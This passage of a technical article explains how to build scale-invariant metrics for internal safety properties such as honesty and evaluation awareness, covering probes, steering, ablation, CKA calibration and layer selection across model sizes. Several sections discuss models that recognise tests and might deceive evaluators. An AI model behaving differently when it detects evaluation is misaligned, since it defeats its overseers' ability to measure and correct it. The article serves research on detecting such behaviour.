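# Scale-invariant metrics for internal safety properties of neural networks

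## What internal safety measurements are and why model size distorts them

Internal safety measurements are numbers that researchers compute from a neural network's inner activity, rather than its output, to judge properties that matter for safety, such as honesty or the ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers want to know how these properties change as models grow. Raw measurements are a poor guide to this because they change with the size of the network, the typical size of the values inside it and the amount of data, even when the property stays the same. A scale-invariant metric does not depend on those things, so a score of 0.6 means the same in a small model as in a large one.

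### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe this stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. After layer $\ell$ the stream is therefore

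$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in layer $k$.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. A model's width is the number of coordinates in its residual stream, and its depth is the number of layers. The norm of an activation is its geometric length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

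A single coordinate of the residual stream usually means little by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no operation in the stream singles out individual coordinates, so a concept can lie along any direction, meaning any unit vector in activation space. Researchers usually assume that a concept such as honesty has its own direction. If so, projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly honesty is present, and adding the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including concepts that networks spread over several interacting subspaces.

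### Four kinds of reading

Probing means training a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a property from activations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) prompted models to answer "True" or "False" under neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions, and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. For each layer, it trained a probe on 5,000 examples to predict the answer, then tested the probe on another 5,000 from topics not used in training, so that the probe could not rely on familiar words. A high score shows that the information is available at that layer, but not that the network uses it.

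Steering tests whether the model uses the honesty direction to produce its answers. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and records how far the answers shift. Experimenters often compute the direction by subtracting the average activation on dishonest text from the average on honest text.

Ablation, by contrast, removes the contribution of a component or a direction. The experimenter replaces that contribution with a neutral value, or with its value from a different prompt, and records how much of the honest behaviour disappears.

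Effective rank is the number of directions that carry most of the variation in a set of activations. The differences between activations for honest and dishonest answers have an effective rank close to 1 if they lie essentially along one line, and close to 40 if they spread evenly over forty directions. Effective rank describes the shape of this distinction inside the network, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular answer was honest.

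### Why compare models of different sizes

The main reason to measure a model's internals is that problems may show up in its behaviour too late. If capability grows faster than alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developers intend), a larger model might be able to deceive, or to recognise a test, before anyone notices. Behavioural tests can't rule this out because, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Tracking an internal measurement from small models to larger ones might give an earlier warning.

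Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tried to find such a trend for test awareness. They probed 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. They reported that the AUROC's distance from 0.5 grows as a power law in model size, and proposed using the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

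The trend did not hold within single model families. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) ran nearly the same procedure on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. In Qwen, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and ended at 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma, it fell with each increase in size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586. The best layer also moved, from 97% of the way through the 3-billion Qwen model to 3% of the way through the 32-billion one. Chaudhary and colleagues had left Qwen out of their main analysis, partly because they suspected that its training data contained benchmark material. Manek ran two checks for memorisation of this benchmark and found no sign of it, though these checks cannot rule out looser exposure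 to writing about AI tests.

It is hard to tell from these two studies how test awareness changes with model size. Both report the best score over all layers, and deeper networks have more layers to choose from, so noise alone raises the maximum as depth increases. This could explain part of a rise in scores with size, but not the fall in Gemma's scores.

Manek's results do support measuring models' internals. Manek also asked each model directly whether an item was a test or real use. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 47.5% of the time, about chance, while its probe had an AUROC of 0.792. Most of the other models showed a gap in the same direction, although the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did about as well when asked (77%) as its probe did. Accuracy and AUROC are different scales, so the size of these gaps means little, but a behavioural test would miss cases where a model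 answers at chance while its probe does much better.

### Why not match features one by one

Comparing models by pairing their features is difficult because the features do not match one to one. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French".

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some features gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, others split into finer ones, and many stayed as they were. In their example of splitting, a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. There is no good way to choose which of these neurons should be matched with the small model's neuron.

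The tools used to measure features can also split them. Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on the same layer of the same model. The larger dictionaries had entries that the smaller ones lacked, as well as finer versions of old entries. They also had entries that combined concepts, as "blue" and "square" might combine into "blue square". The researchers broke down an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Because the model was the same throughout, the number of features depended on the dictionary. Anyone who gives a larger model a larger dictionary, as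 is natural, should therefore expect splits whether or not the model's representations have changed.

The split also need not reflect anything in the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction by Makelov and colleagues with data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries scored better on the autoencoder's training objective than the best possible dictionary of two entries.

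Pairings are also unstable when only the random seed changes. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same between training runs. Agreement can be much higher, as in a control that Shi and colleagues describe, where 94% of the entries in one dictionary of 3,072 had a close counterpart in a second run. Because agreement depends on the set-up, it is an awkward basis for comparing models of different sizes. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) report in *SharedSAE* that pairing entries between different models by how their activity correlates matches only a minority. They instead train one shared dictionary, which keeps 96.6% of the explained variance that separate dictionaries achieve. Their four models all have about a billion parameters, though, so this is evidence about different families but little evidence about different sizes.

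The best evidence for matching comes from *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, by Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025). They fitted a linear map plus a constant shift between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. A probe transferred this way from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one worked about as well as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that set the response language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. When they started a computation in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and finished it in the 9-billion-parameter one, the prediction loss was 39% higher than the larger model's own loss.

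So a good deal carries over within a family, and I expect matching to remain useful for finding directions. The worry for safety is that a linear map out of a narrow model reaches at most as many independent directions as the narrow model has coordinates, so a property that appears only in the larger model may lie outside their span. The alternative is to let each model have its own directions and compare a summary: the size of an effect, the share of a behaviour, a count of directions or an error rate.

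### Two invented models

The worked examples use two invented models. We assume that each residual stream coordinate has a typical size of 1 in both models, so the norm of an activation is the square root of the width.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Layers | 24 | 80 |
| Activation norm | 32 | 90.5 |
| Steering vector of length 8, relative to the norm | 25% | 9% |
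| Vector length needed for 25% | 8 | 22.6 |

The fourth row is the most important. If an experimenter adds a vector of the same length to both models, the small one receives almost three times the relative dose, which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation.

Depth and sample size also distort readings. Layer 12 is halfway through the small model but 15% of the way through the large one. With 500 prompts and one activation from each, the effective rank cannot exceed 500 in either model, even if the large one uses more directions. A linear probe trained on 4,000 examples can fit almost any labels perfectly in 8,192 coordinates, even random ones, but generally cannot in 1,024. Its null baseline (the score it gets when the property is absent) on those training examples therefore differs between the models.

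Real models are less regular than these two. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that activation norms in the Qwen3 family rise and fall as model size increases instead of rising smoothly, so the norm has to be measured rather than calculated from the width.

### A changing ruler and a changing property

When a measurement differs between two models, either the scale of measurement has changed, or the property has, or both. Suppose a steering vector of length 8 raises the rate of honest answers by 20 percentage points in the small model and by 7 in the large one. The relative dose is 25% in the small model and 9% in the large one. If the effect is roughly proportional to the dose at these strengths, both models gain about 0.8 points for each percent of dose, and the change in scale explains the whole difference. Comparing only the raw gains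 would make the large model seem much harder to steer towards honesty.

Now the experimenter lengthens the vector in the large model to 22.6, which makes the relative doses equal. If the rate of honest answers rises by 20 points, the two models respond alike. If it rises by only 12, the relative dose cannot explain the difference, and a scale-invariant metric should show it, because the property itself can still vary with model size. However, Wu and colleagues note that equal relative doses need not have equal effects on the computation.

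A real ablation shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of model size from a change in how the model works. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to French text and fixed one of them at zero in each model. Prediction loss on French rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The larger model may rely less on any single neuron for French, but one neuron is also a much smaller share of that model, which has about 524,000 neurons to the small model's 12,000 or so. The effect shrank by a factor of 40 while the neuron's share of the network shrank by a factor of 44. The near match may be a coincidence, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone whether the handling of French changed as well.

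Correcting for model size can also remove real differences between models. For example, dividing each model's steering effect by the largest effect that steering achieves in that model would give every model a maximum of 1. This maximum is scale-invariant, but it would be 1 even if the large model were almost impossible to steer towards honesty.

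## What a metric must hold fixed as models grow

To separate a change of scale from a change in the property, it helps to write a model's score as

$$s = a + b\,q$$

where $q$ is the amount of the property in the model, $a$ is the score that the model would get with none of it, and $b$ is how much the score rises for each unit of the property. Comparisons between sizes go wrong when $a$ or $b$ depends on the size of the network. Dividing each model's steering effect by its own maximum is a mistake of this kind, because it gives every model a different $b$.

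### Four requirements

A model without the property must get the same known score at every size, so $a$ should be 0 in both models, or another shared value such as 0.5 for AUROC. Otherwise a large model can score 0.3 while having none of the property. One unit of the metric must also represent the same amount of the property in both models, so $b$ should be equal.

Researchers must also know the metric's ceiling, the highest score a model can actually reach, which may be lower than the mathematical maximum. Otherwise, when scores level off, they cannot tell whether the model has stopped changing or the metric has reached its ceiling.

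Finally, rotating or rescaling all the activations together should not change the score. Rotating every activation in the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match gives a network with the same outputs. Most transformers also normalise the stream before each layer uses it, so the overall length of activations is largely arbitrary too.

Training can also leave arbitrary differences in scale between directions of a network's internal code. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. Stretching some directions of the compressed code and shrinking others doesn't harm the rebuilt input, because the second half of the network can undo it. Under plain gradient descent, the random starting weights determined how much stretching remained, and none of 48 pairs agreed closely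 on the distances between inputs, however much data they had. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removed the problem. A metric unaffected by all such stretching would also be unable to show whether honesty accounts for much of the variation in the activations or almost none.

Every comparison between models depends on this indifference to rotation and rescaling. The other requirements matter for some comparisons and not for others.

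| Comparison | Example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The large model has some of the property and the small one has none | Zero |
| Ranking | The large model has more of it | Zero and unit, or any rising curve that both models share |
| Difference | Fine-tuning added as much in the large model as in the small one | Unit |
| Ratio | The large model has twice as much | Zero and unit |
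| Share of the maximum | The large model has 80% of what is possible | Zero, unit and ceiling |

### Why unrelated networks look similar

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows how far a metric's zero point can shift with model size, using measures of similarity between two networks' activations. This similarity is not a safety property, but similar problems affect other scores that combine many coordinates or come from a search over many layers.

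One common measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). The experimenter feeds the same $n$ inputs to two networks of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$ and computes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert C_{xy}\rVert^2}{\lVert C_{xx}\rVert\,\lVert C_{yy}\rVert}$$

Here $C_{xy}$ holds the covariance of every coordinate of one network with every coordinate of the other, $C_{xx}$ and $C_{yy}$ hold the covariances within each network, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. It does not change under rotation or overall rescaling.

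Now suppose that the networks are unrelated and that all coordinates are independent with variance 1. The score is still not zero:

1. Each true covariance between the networks is 0, but an estimate from $n$ inputs misses by about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. Its square averages $1/(n-1)$.
2. There are $d_x d_y$ of these entries, so the numerator averages $d_x d_y/(n-1)$.
3. Within a network, each coordinate has a covariance of about 1 with itself. This makes $\lVert C_{xx}\rVert$ about $\sqrt{d_x}$ and $\lVert C_{yy}\rVert$ about $\sqrt{d_y}$.
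4. Dividing gives $\sqrt{d_x d_y}/(n-1)$, which is about $d/n$ when both widths are $d$.

This holds when $d$ is well below $n$. In wider networks, chance covariances within each network also enlarge the denominator, and the baseline becomes roughly $d/(n+d)$. If we compare each of our two invented models with an unrelated network of the same width on 1,024 inputs, the small model scores about 0.50 and the large one about 0.89.

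Real coordinates are correlated, so width overstates the problem. Shi and colleagues' exact formula for the expected CKA after random pairing has the same form, but replaces each width with the participation ratio, a measure of effective rank. A network with 8,192 coordinates and a participation ratio of 20 would have a baseline of only 0.02. But when Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths on the same 1,024 images, the score that chance alone could produce still rose with total width (correlation 0.88).

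The overlap expected by chance between two networks' neighbourhoods, by contrast, does not depend on network width. For each input, the experimenter lists the $k$ nearest other inputs in each network and calculates the share that appears in both lists. If the networks are unrelated, each input on one list has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of being on the other, where $n$ is the total number of inputs. The expected share is therefore $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

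### Searching over layers

Researchers often do not know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the maximum score. With $L_A$ layers in one network and $L_B$ in the other, there are $M = L_A L_B$ pairs. Suppose that each pair's chance score has mean $\mu$ and exceeds it by $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The probability that at least one of the $M$ scores exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ is then at most $M e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. This bound drops below 1 when $t$ passes $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$ and shrinks very fast beyond that, so the expected maximum is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$ above $\mu$.

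The argument does not require the layers to be independent. Independent noise comes close to this limit, while neighbouring layers of a real network resemble each other and so offer fewer separate chances. When Gröger and colleagues replaced activations with pure noise, the maximum CKA was clearly higher for networks of 128 layers than for networks of 2.

When a probe's score is taken from its best layer, $M$ is the number of layers. If each layer's AUROC has noise of 0.04, choosing the best layer can add about 0.10 in our 24-layer model and 0.12 in the 80-layer one, a difference of only 0.02. Manek's best scores for the Qwen models spanned 0.10, so with this much noise the difference in depth would explain only a small part of the spread.

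### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth by measuring what chance produces in the very networks under study:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one network, so that each activation in the other network now sits opposite the activation for a random input.
3. Recompute the score, and repeat with new shuffles. They recommend at least 200.
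4. Sort the true score and the shuffled scores together and read off the critical value $\tau$. At the 5% level with 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
5. Rescale so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1, and set negative results to 0:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Shuffling leaves each network's own activations untouched, including their width, lengths and correlations. It removes only the correspondence between the networks.

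Suppose both of our invented models have a raw similarity of 0.60 to some reference network. With a threshold of 0.20, the small model's calibrated score is $(0.60-0.20)/0.80 = 0.50$. With a threshold of 0.50, the large model's calibrated score is $(0.60-0.50)/0.50 = 0.20$. The large model would need a raw similarity of 0.75 to match the small model's calibrated score.

When the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled score must be a maximum too. The experimenter applies the same shuffle to all layers, recomputes the score for every layer pair, keeps the largest, and repeats the process with new shuffles. In the noise tests, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper networks higher scores.

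If the inputs are interchangeable, the method gives an unrelated pair of networks a positive score at most 5% of the time. Prompts written from a few templates are not interchangeable, so the experimenter has to shuffle them in a way that keeps the template groups intact. The method also works only when there is a pairing that shuffling can break, such as the one between activations and labels in a probe. A steering effect has no such pairing, so it has to be compared with a different reference, such as the effect of random directions.

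### Do large models converge?

The method has so far been used mainly to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images and taking the maximum score over all layer pairs.

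Before calibration, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models was 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.85 for neighbourhood overlap. After calibration, it was 0.45 for CKA and 0.84 for overlap. The paper concludes that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence they converge on overall geometry. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, so calibration changed the trend without removing the similarity. P-values alone would not have shown the change in trend, because most pairs had the lowest p-value possible with 500 shuffles.

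Shi and colleagues object that calibrating a maximum can remove a trend. The layer pair with the highest chance score sets the threshold, and it need not be the pair where the networks really match. In the invented example, the large model's threshold of 0.50 might come from its last layers, while the match of 0.60 lies in the middle layers, where the threshold is 0.20, as in the small model. If both models are calibrated at the middle layers, they both score 0.50, and the large model's score no longer drops to 0.20.

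They found this pattern in real model families. They measured the trend as a rank correlation between model size and maximum CKA. A correlation of 1 means that maximum CKA rises with every increase in model size.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families at layers fixed in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Still, the loss of the CKA trend is weak evidence against convergence. Choosing layers beforehand looks safer than searching for them and correcting afterwards.

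The two groups also disagree about a version of CKA that already corrects for chance at each layer pair. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration cut its trend from 0.65 to −0.01, whereas Shi and colleagues saw changes of at most 0.06. The results may differ because Gröger and colleagues pooled three model families, while Shi and colleagues followed one at a time.

Preparing the activations differently can have an even larger effect. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each activation to length 1. Shi and colleagues found a CKA trend of 0.70 across the BLOOMZ models at mid-depth with this clipping, and −1.00 without it. A few very large coordinates can evidently reverse a trend, so the preparation has to be the same in every model, and it's worth checking more than one version.

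*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. The study linked all inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total length, and compared the trees of two models. After calibration, the overlap between trees rose with model size much as neighbourhood overlap did. When the comparison also required the lengths of shared links to agree, the trend flattened. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little evidence about global structure.

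The trend may also have stopped. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, extended the original comparison to 55 language models. Recent models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge tests were no longer more similar to vision models, although the trend partly continued when they ranked models by next-word prediction.

### Thresholds and ceilings

The formula $s = a + bq$ assumes that a one-unit change in $s$ reflects the same change in $q$ everywhere on the scale. Many scores are nonlinear in $q$, which can create a trend or hide one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this point in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* about emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$ and passes a task only if all $L$ tokens are right. If errors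 are independent, it passes with probability $p^L$. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 across three model sizes, the pass rate for five-token answers rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which looks like a late jump. The expected number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability as models grow come from the choice of metric, using arithmetic tasks with GPT-3 models. Scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, rather than by whether the whole answer was correct, turned the jump into steady improvement. Larger test sets also showed that the small models did better than chance, though their accuracy had measured as zero on smaller sets. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified appeared under two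 scores, neither of which gives credit for near misses.

A hard cutoff is the extreme case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises with the logarithm of model size, $z = a\log N + b$, and a test that reports only whether $z$ exceeds a threshold. The test result jumps from 0 to 1 even though $z$ rises smoothly. A safety test that marks each model as "deceptive" or "not deceptive" has this form.

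The same curvature makes changes near a ceiling look smaller. Suppose a steering vector multiplies the odds of an honest answer by 2.7 in both a small model and a large one. If the small model starts at 50% honest answers, it rises to 73%. If the large one starts at 95%, it rises only to 98% and seems harder to steer. AUROC also flattens near its ceiling. If the readings for honest and dishonest text follow normal curves of equal spread, moving their means from one standard deviation apart to two raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.92, but moving them from three to four raises it only from 0.98 to nearly 1.

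Later work accepts that the choice of score can create jumps, but not that it explains all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models at many points during training on two sets of exam questions. Performance rose sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability of the correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to tasks such as modular arithmetic that still show jumps under continuous scores. It also criticises the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its cutoff.

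*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a different kind of break, which remained under a continuous score. Small models that learned addition from different random seeds fell into distinct clusters of better and worse runs. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, while others also appear in continuous scores and in internal representations during training. A jump in a thresholded score is therefore a reason to check the underlying continuous quantity, where a real break should still be visible.

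### What calibration leaves open

Calibration fixes the zero and keeps the maximum at 1, but a score between them can still represent different true amounts at different model sizes. The rescaling recovers the true amount $q$ only if the raw score equals $\tau + (1-\tau)q$. This holds for CKA in a simple case. Suppose that each coordinate in one network has a weakly correlated partner in the other, so that the true CKA is 0.25. With 1,024 inputs, our small model would have a raw score of about 0.63 against a baseline of 0.50, and the large one about 0.92 against 0.89. With the baseline as the threshold $\tau$, both calibrated scores are 0.25. The relationship may not hold for other metrics or for less regular activations.

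Neighbourhood overlap can depend heavily on the number of inputs, even after correction for chance. Koepke and colleagues measured it for one language model and one vision model, always with 10 neighbours. The score fell by a factor of 17, from 0.135 on 1,024 inputs to 0.008 on 15 million. Correcting for chance changed these values by at most 0.009, so the zero was almost right in both cases. Agreement was much harder on the larger set because the 10 nearest neighbours were fewer than one in a million of the inputs, compared with 1% of the smaller set. When the researchers set the number of neighbours to 1% of the inputs instead, the score stayed stable.

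They take the fall in overlap as evidence that text and image models share only coarse structure, because two language models or two vision models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 as the data grew. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change in scale. Both explanations can be right, since a larger set of inputs tests for finer agreement, which text and image models may well lack. Comparisons across model sizes should keep both the number of inputs and the share counted as neighbours fixed.

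Expressing a score as a percentage of a measured ceiling helps, but it does not give the score a fixed unit either. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between two vision models as a realistic maximum for the agreement between vision and language. Vision and language models reached 83–92% of that maximum by CKA, but only 51–58% by a measure that compares the full ranking of distances between inputs. A given percentage of the ceiling therefore means different things for different metrics, and could mean different things for one metric at two model sizes. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has no ground-truth scale. Researchers can test the unit only on models where the true difference is known, for example by widening a network without changing what it computes and checking that the score stays the same.

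## Choosing the models, the size axis and the layers

Released models rarely differ only in size, unlike a network and a widened copy that computes the same thing. The models in a size series (one family that a developer offers in several sizes) come from separate training runs, and developers usually change the training recipe along with the size.

### What else changes with size

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the details for that family's three models:

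| | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, in billions | 2.6 | 9.2 | 27.2 |
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 | 4,608 |
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 46 |
| Training tokens, in trillions | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Learned from a larger model | yes | yes | no |
| Parameters × tokens, relative to 2B | 1 | 14 | 68 |

The two smaller models learned by distillation, which trains a model to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just to predict the token that actually came next. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with distillation and 60.3 without it. So if a probe's score changes between the 9B and 27B models, the training method could be a reason, as well as size.

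Other families have similar problems. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation at every size, but the training text still grows from 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model to 14 trillion for the 27B model. In Qwen 2.5, depth does not rise steadily with size, since the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model has 28 (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). The 7B model is also the smallest in the series with separate matrices for embedding input tokens and for predicting output tokens. The Pythia family is closer to a controlled series because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order. However, these are fairly weak base models and may have little test awareness to measure.

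### One family or several

Using several model families shows whether a trend is general, but pooling their results can create a trend that no family has. Suppose one family scores 0.70 at 1 billion parameters and 0.65 at 4 billion, and another scores 0.80 at 20 billion and 0.75 at 70 billion. Scores fall with size in both families, yet a line fitted to all four points rises.

Differences between model families can easily be mistaken for an effect of size. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar a model's layers are to one another, relative to a model whose layers all add unrelated outputs. The gap from this reference was 23–28% in five Pythia models and 40–41% in three OLMo-2 models, and roughly constant across sizes within each family. A study that took its small models from Pythia and its large ones from OLMo-2 would therefore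 find that the gap rises with size, entirely because of the change in family.

The remedy is to give each family its own line,

$$s = c_f + \beta_f \log N$$

where $N$ is model size and $c_f$ and $\beta_f$ are the level and slope for family $f$. A general trend should appear as similar slopes. This requires at least three sizes per family, and preferably five or more, since a line fits any two points perfectly.

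### Base or chat-tuned, and at what precision

Developers usually release a base model, which only predicts text, and a chat-tuned version with further training on instructions and conversations. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probed both versions of many models for test awareness. In Gemma 3, the best AUROC over all layers moved in different directions:

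| Gemma 3 | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.696 |
| Chat-tuned | 0.680 | 0.755 | 0.810 |

A study would find steady growth in the chat-tuned models alone but not in the base models. Tuning also mattered more than size when the researchers asked 37 models directly whether a conversation was a test. Tuning raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.07.

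Chat-tuned models are also trained on conversations formatted with a template, a fixed set of markers around each turn. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three templates on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default gave a substantially higher peak AUROC than the other two. Base models have no standard template, so the fairest comparison between base and tuned versions uses identical plain text for both, with the template as a separate condition.

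Numerical precision can also vary with model size. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 280 gigabytes at 32 bits per number and 140 at 16 bits, so researchers often compress large models more than small ones. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024, its available values are 4 apart, so rounding can erase small differences in very large coordinates. The simplest solution is to run every model at the precision that the largest one needs and to repeat one small model at 32 bits as a check. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports running the model in bfloat16 and training the probes at 32 bits, which is a reasonable setup to copy.

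### What counts as size

The largest Gemma 2 model has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest and is twice as wide. Its training compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, is about 70 times as large. If a score rose by 0.07 between the two models, the slope would be 0.07 per tenfold increase in parameters but 0.04 per tenfold increase in compute.

Parameter count is the usual measure of size because developers publish it, but it covers different things in different models. The embedding table holds 23% of the parameters in the smallest Gemma 2 model and 4% in the largest. In mixture-of-experts models, each token uses only some of the parameters, so the count can be either the total or the number used per token.

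Width and depth are the right axes for checking a metric for artefacts, since chance baselines depend on them directly. Training compute is better for forecasting what a developer would get by scaling up the same recipe, although it leaves out the compute used for any teacher model.

Measured capability makes it easier to compare model families of different ages, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses it as the axis for lie detection. Ranking by capability can reverse the order by parameter count. For example, the index the paper uses places a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 reasoning model above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. But capability is a less suitable axis for test awareness, because capability scores come from tests, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could shift its own position on the axis.

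### Relative depth

To compare layers in networks of different depths, researchers usually divide the layer number by the total number of layers:

$$r = \ell / L$$

Layer 12 of our small invented model and layer 40 of the large one both have a relative depth of 0.5. Layer numbering needs a fixed convention, because reading the stream before a layer instead of after it shifts $r$ by 0.04 in the 24-layer model and by about 0.01 in the 80-layer one. Readings at the end of the network also need care. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its values at relative depth 1 may not match its other results, because a normalisation step separates the two readings.

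There is good evidence that relative depth is roughly the right way to match layers across model sizes. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained linear maps from every layer of the 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model to every layer of the 14B one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

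In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 models by checking which of 2,048 web texts had the most similar activations at each layer. The best-matching layers were again at roughly proportional depths, but not evenly so. Between Mistral 7B, with 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B, with 80, the early layers matched almost one to one, while the larger model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer in the smaller one. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs about 15 to 20 layers to parse its input. Comparing the two models at 50% depth would pair Mistral's layer 16 with Llama's layer 40, but the closest match for Mistral's layer 16 is probably much earlier in Llama.

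One alternative is to match layers by their neighbours. The researcher picks a layer in the small model, finds the layer in the large model that agrees with it best on neutral text, and then measures the safety property. The matching is less precise near the end of the network, where adjacent layers are much alike.

The token position must also stay the same. Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's activation can be hundreds of times longer than typical, peaking at 310 times at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. An average over tokens should exclude the first token in every model.

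### Choosing a layer on held-out data

If the best layer is unknown, the data that selects it must be separate from the data that scores it:

1. Compute a direction at every layer from the training prompts.
2. Score all layers on a validation set and pick the best one.
3. Score that layer alone on a test set that played no part in the choice.

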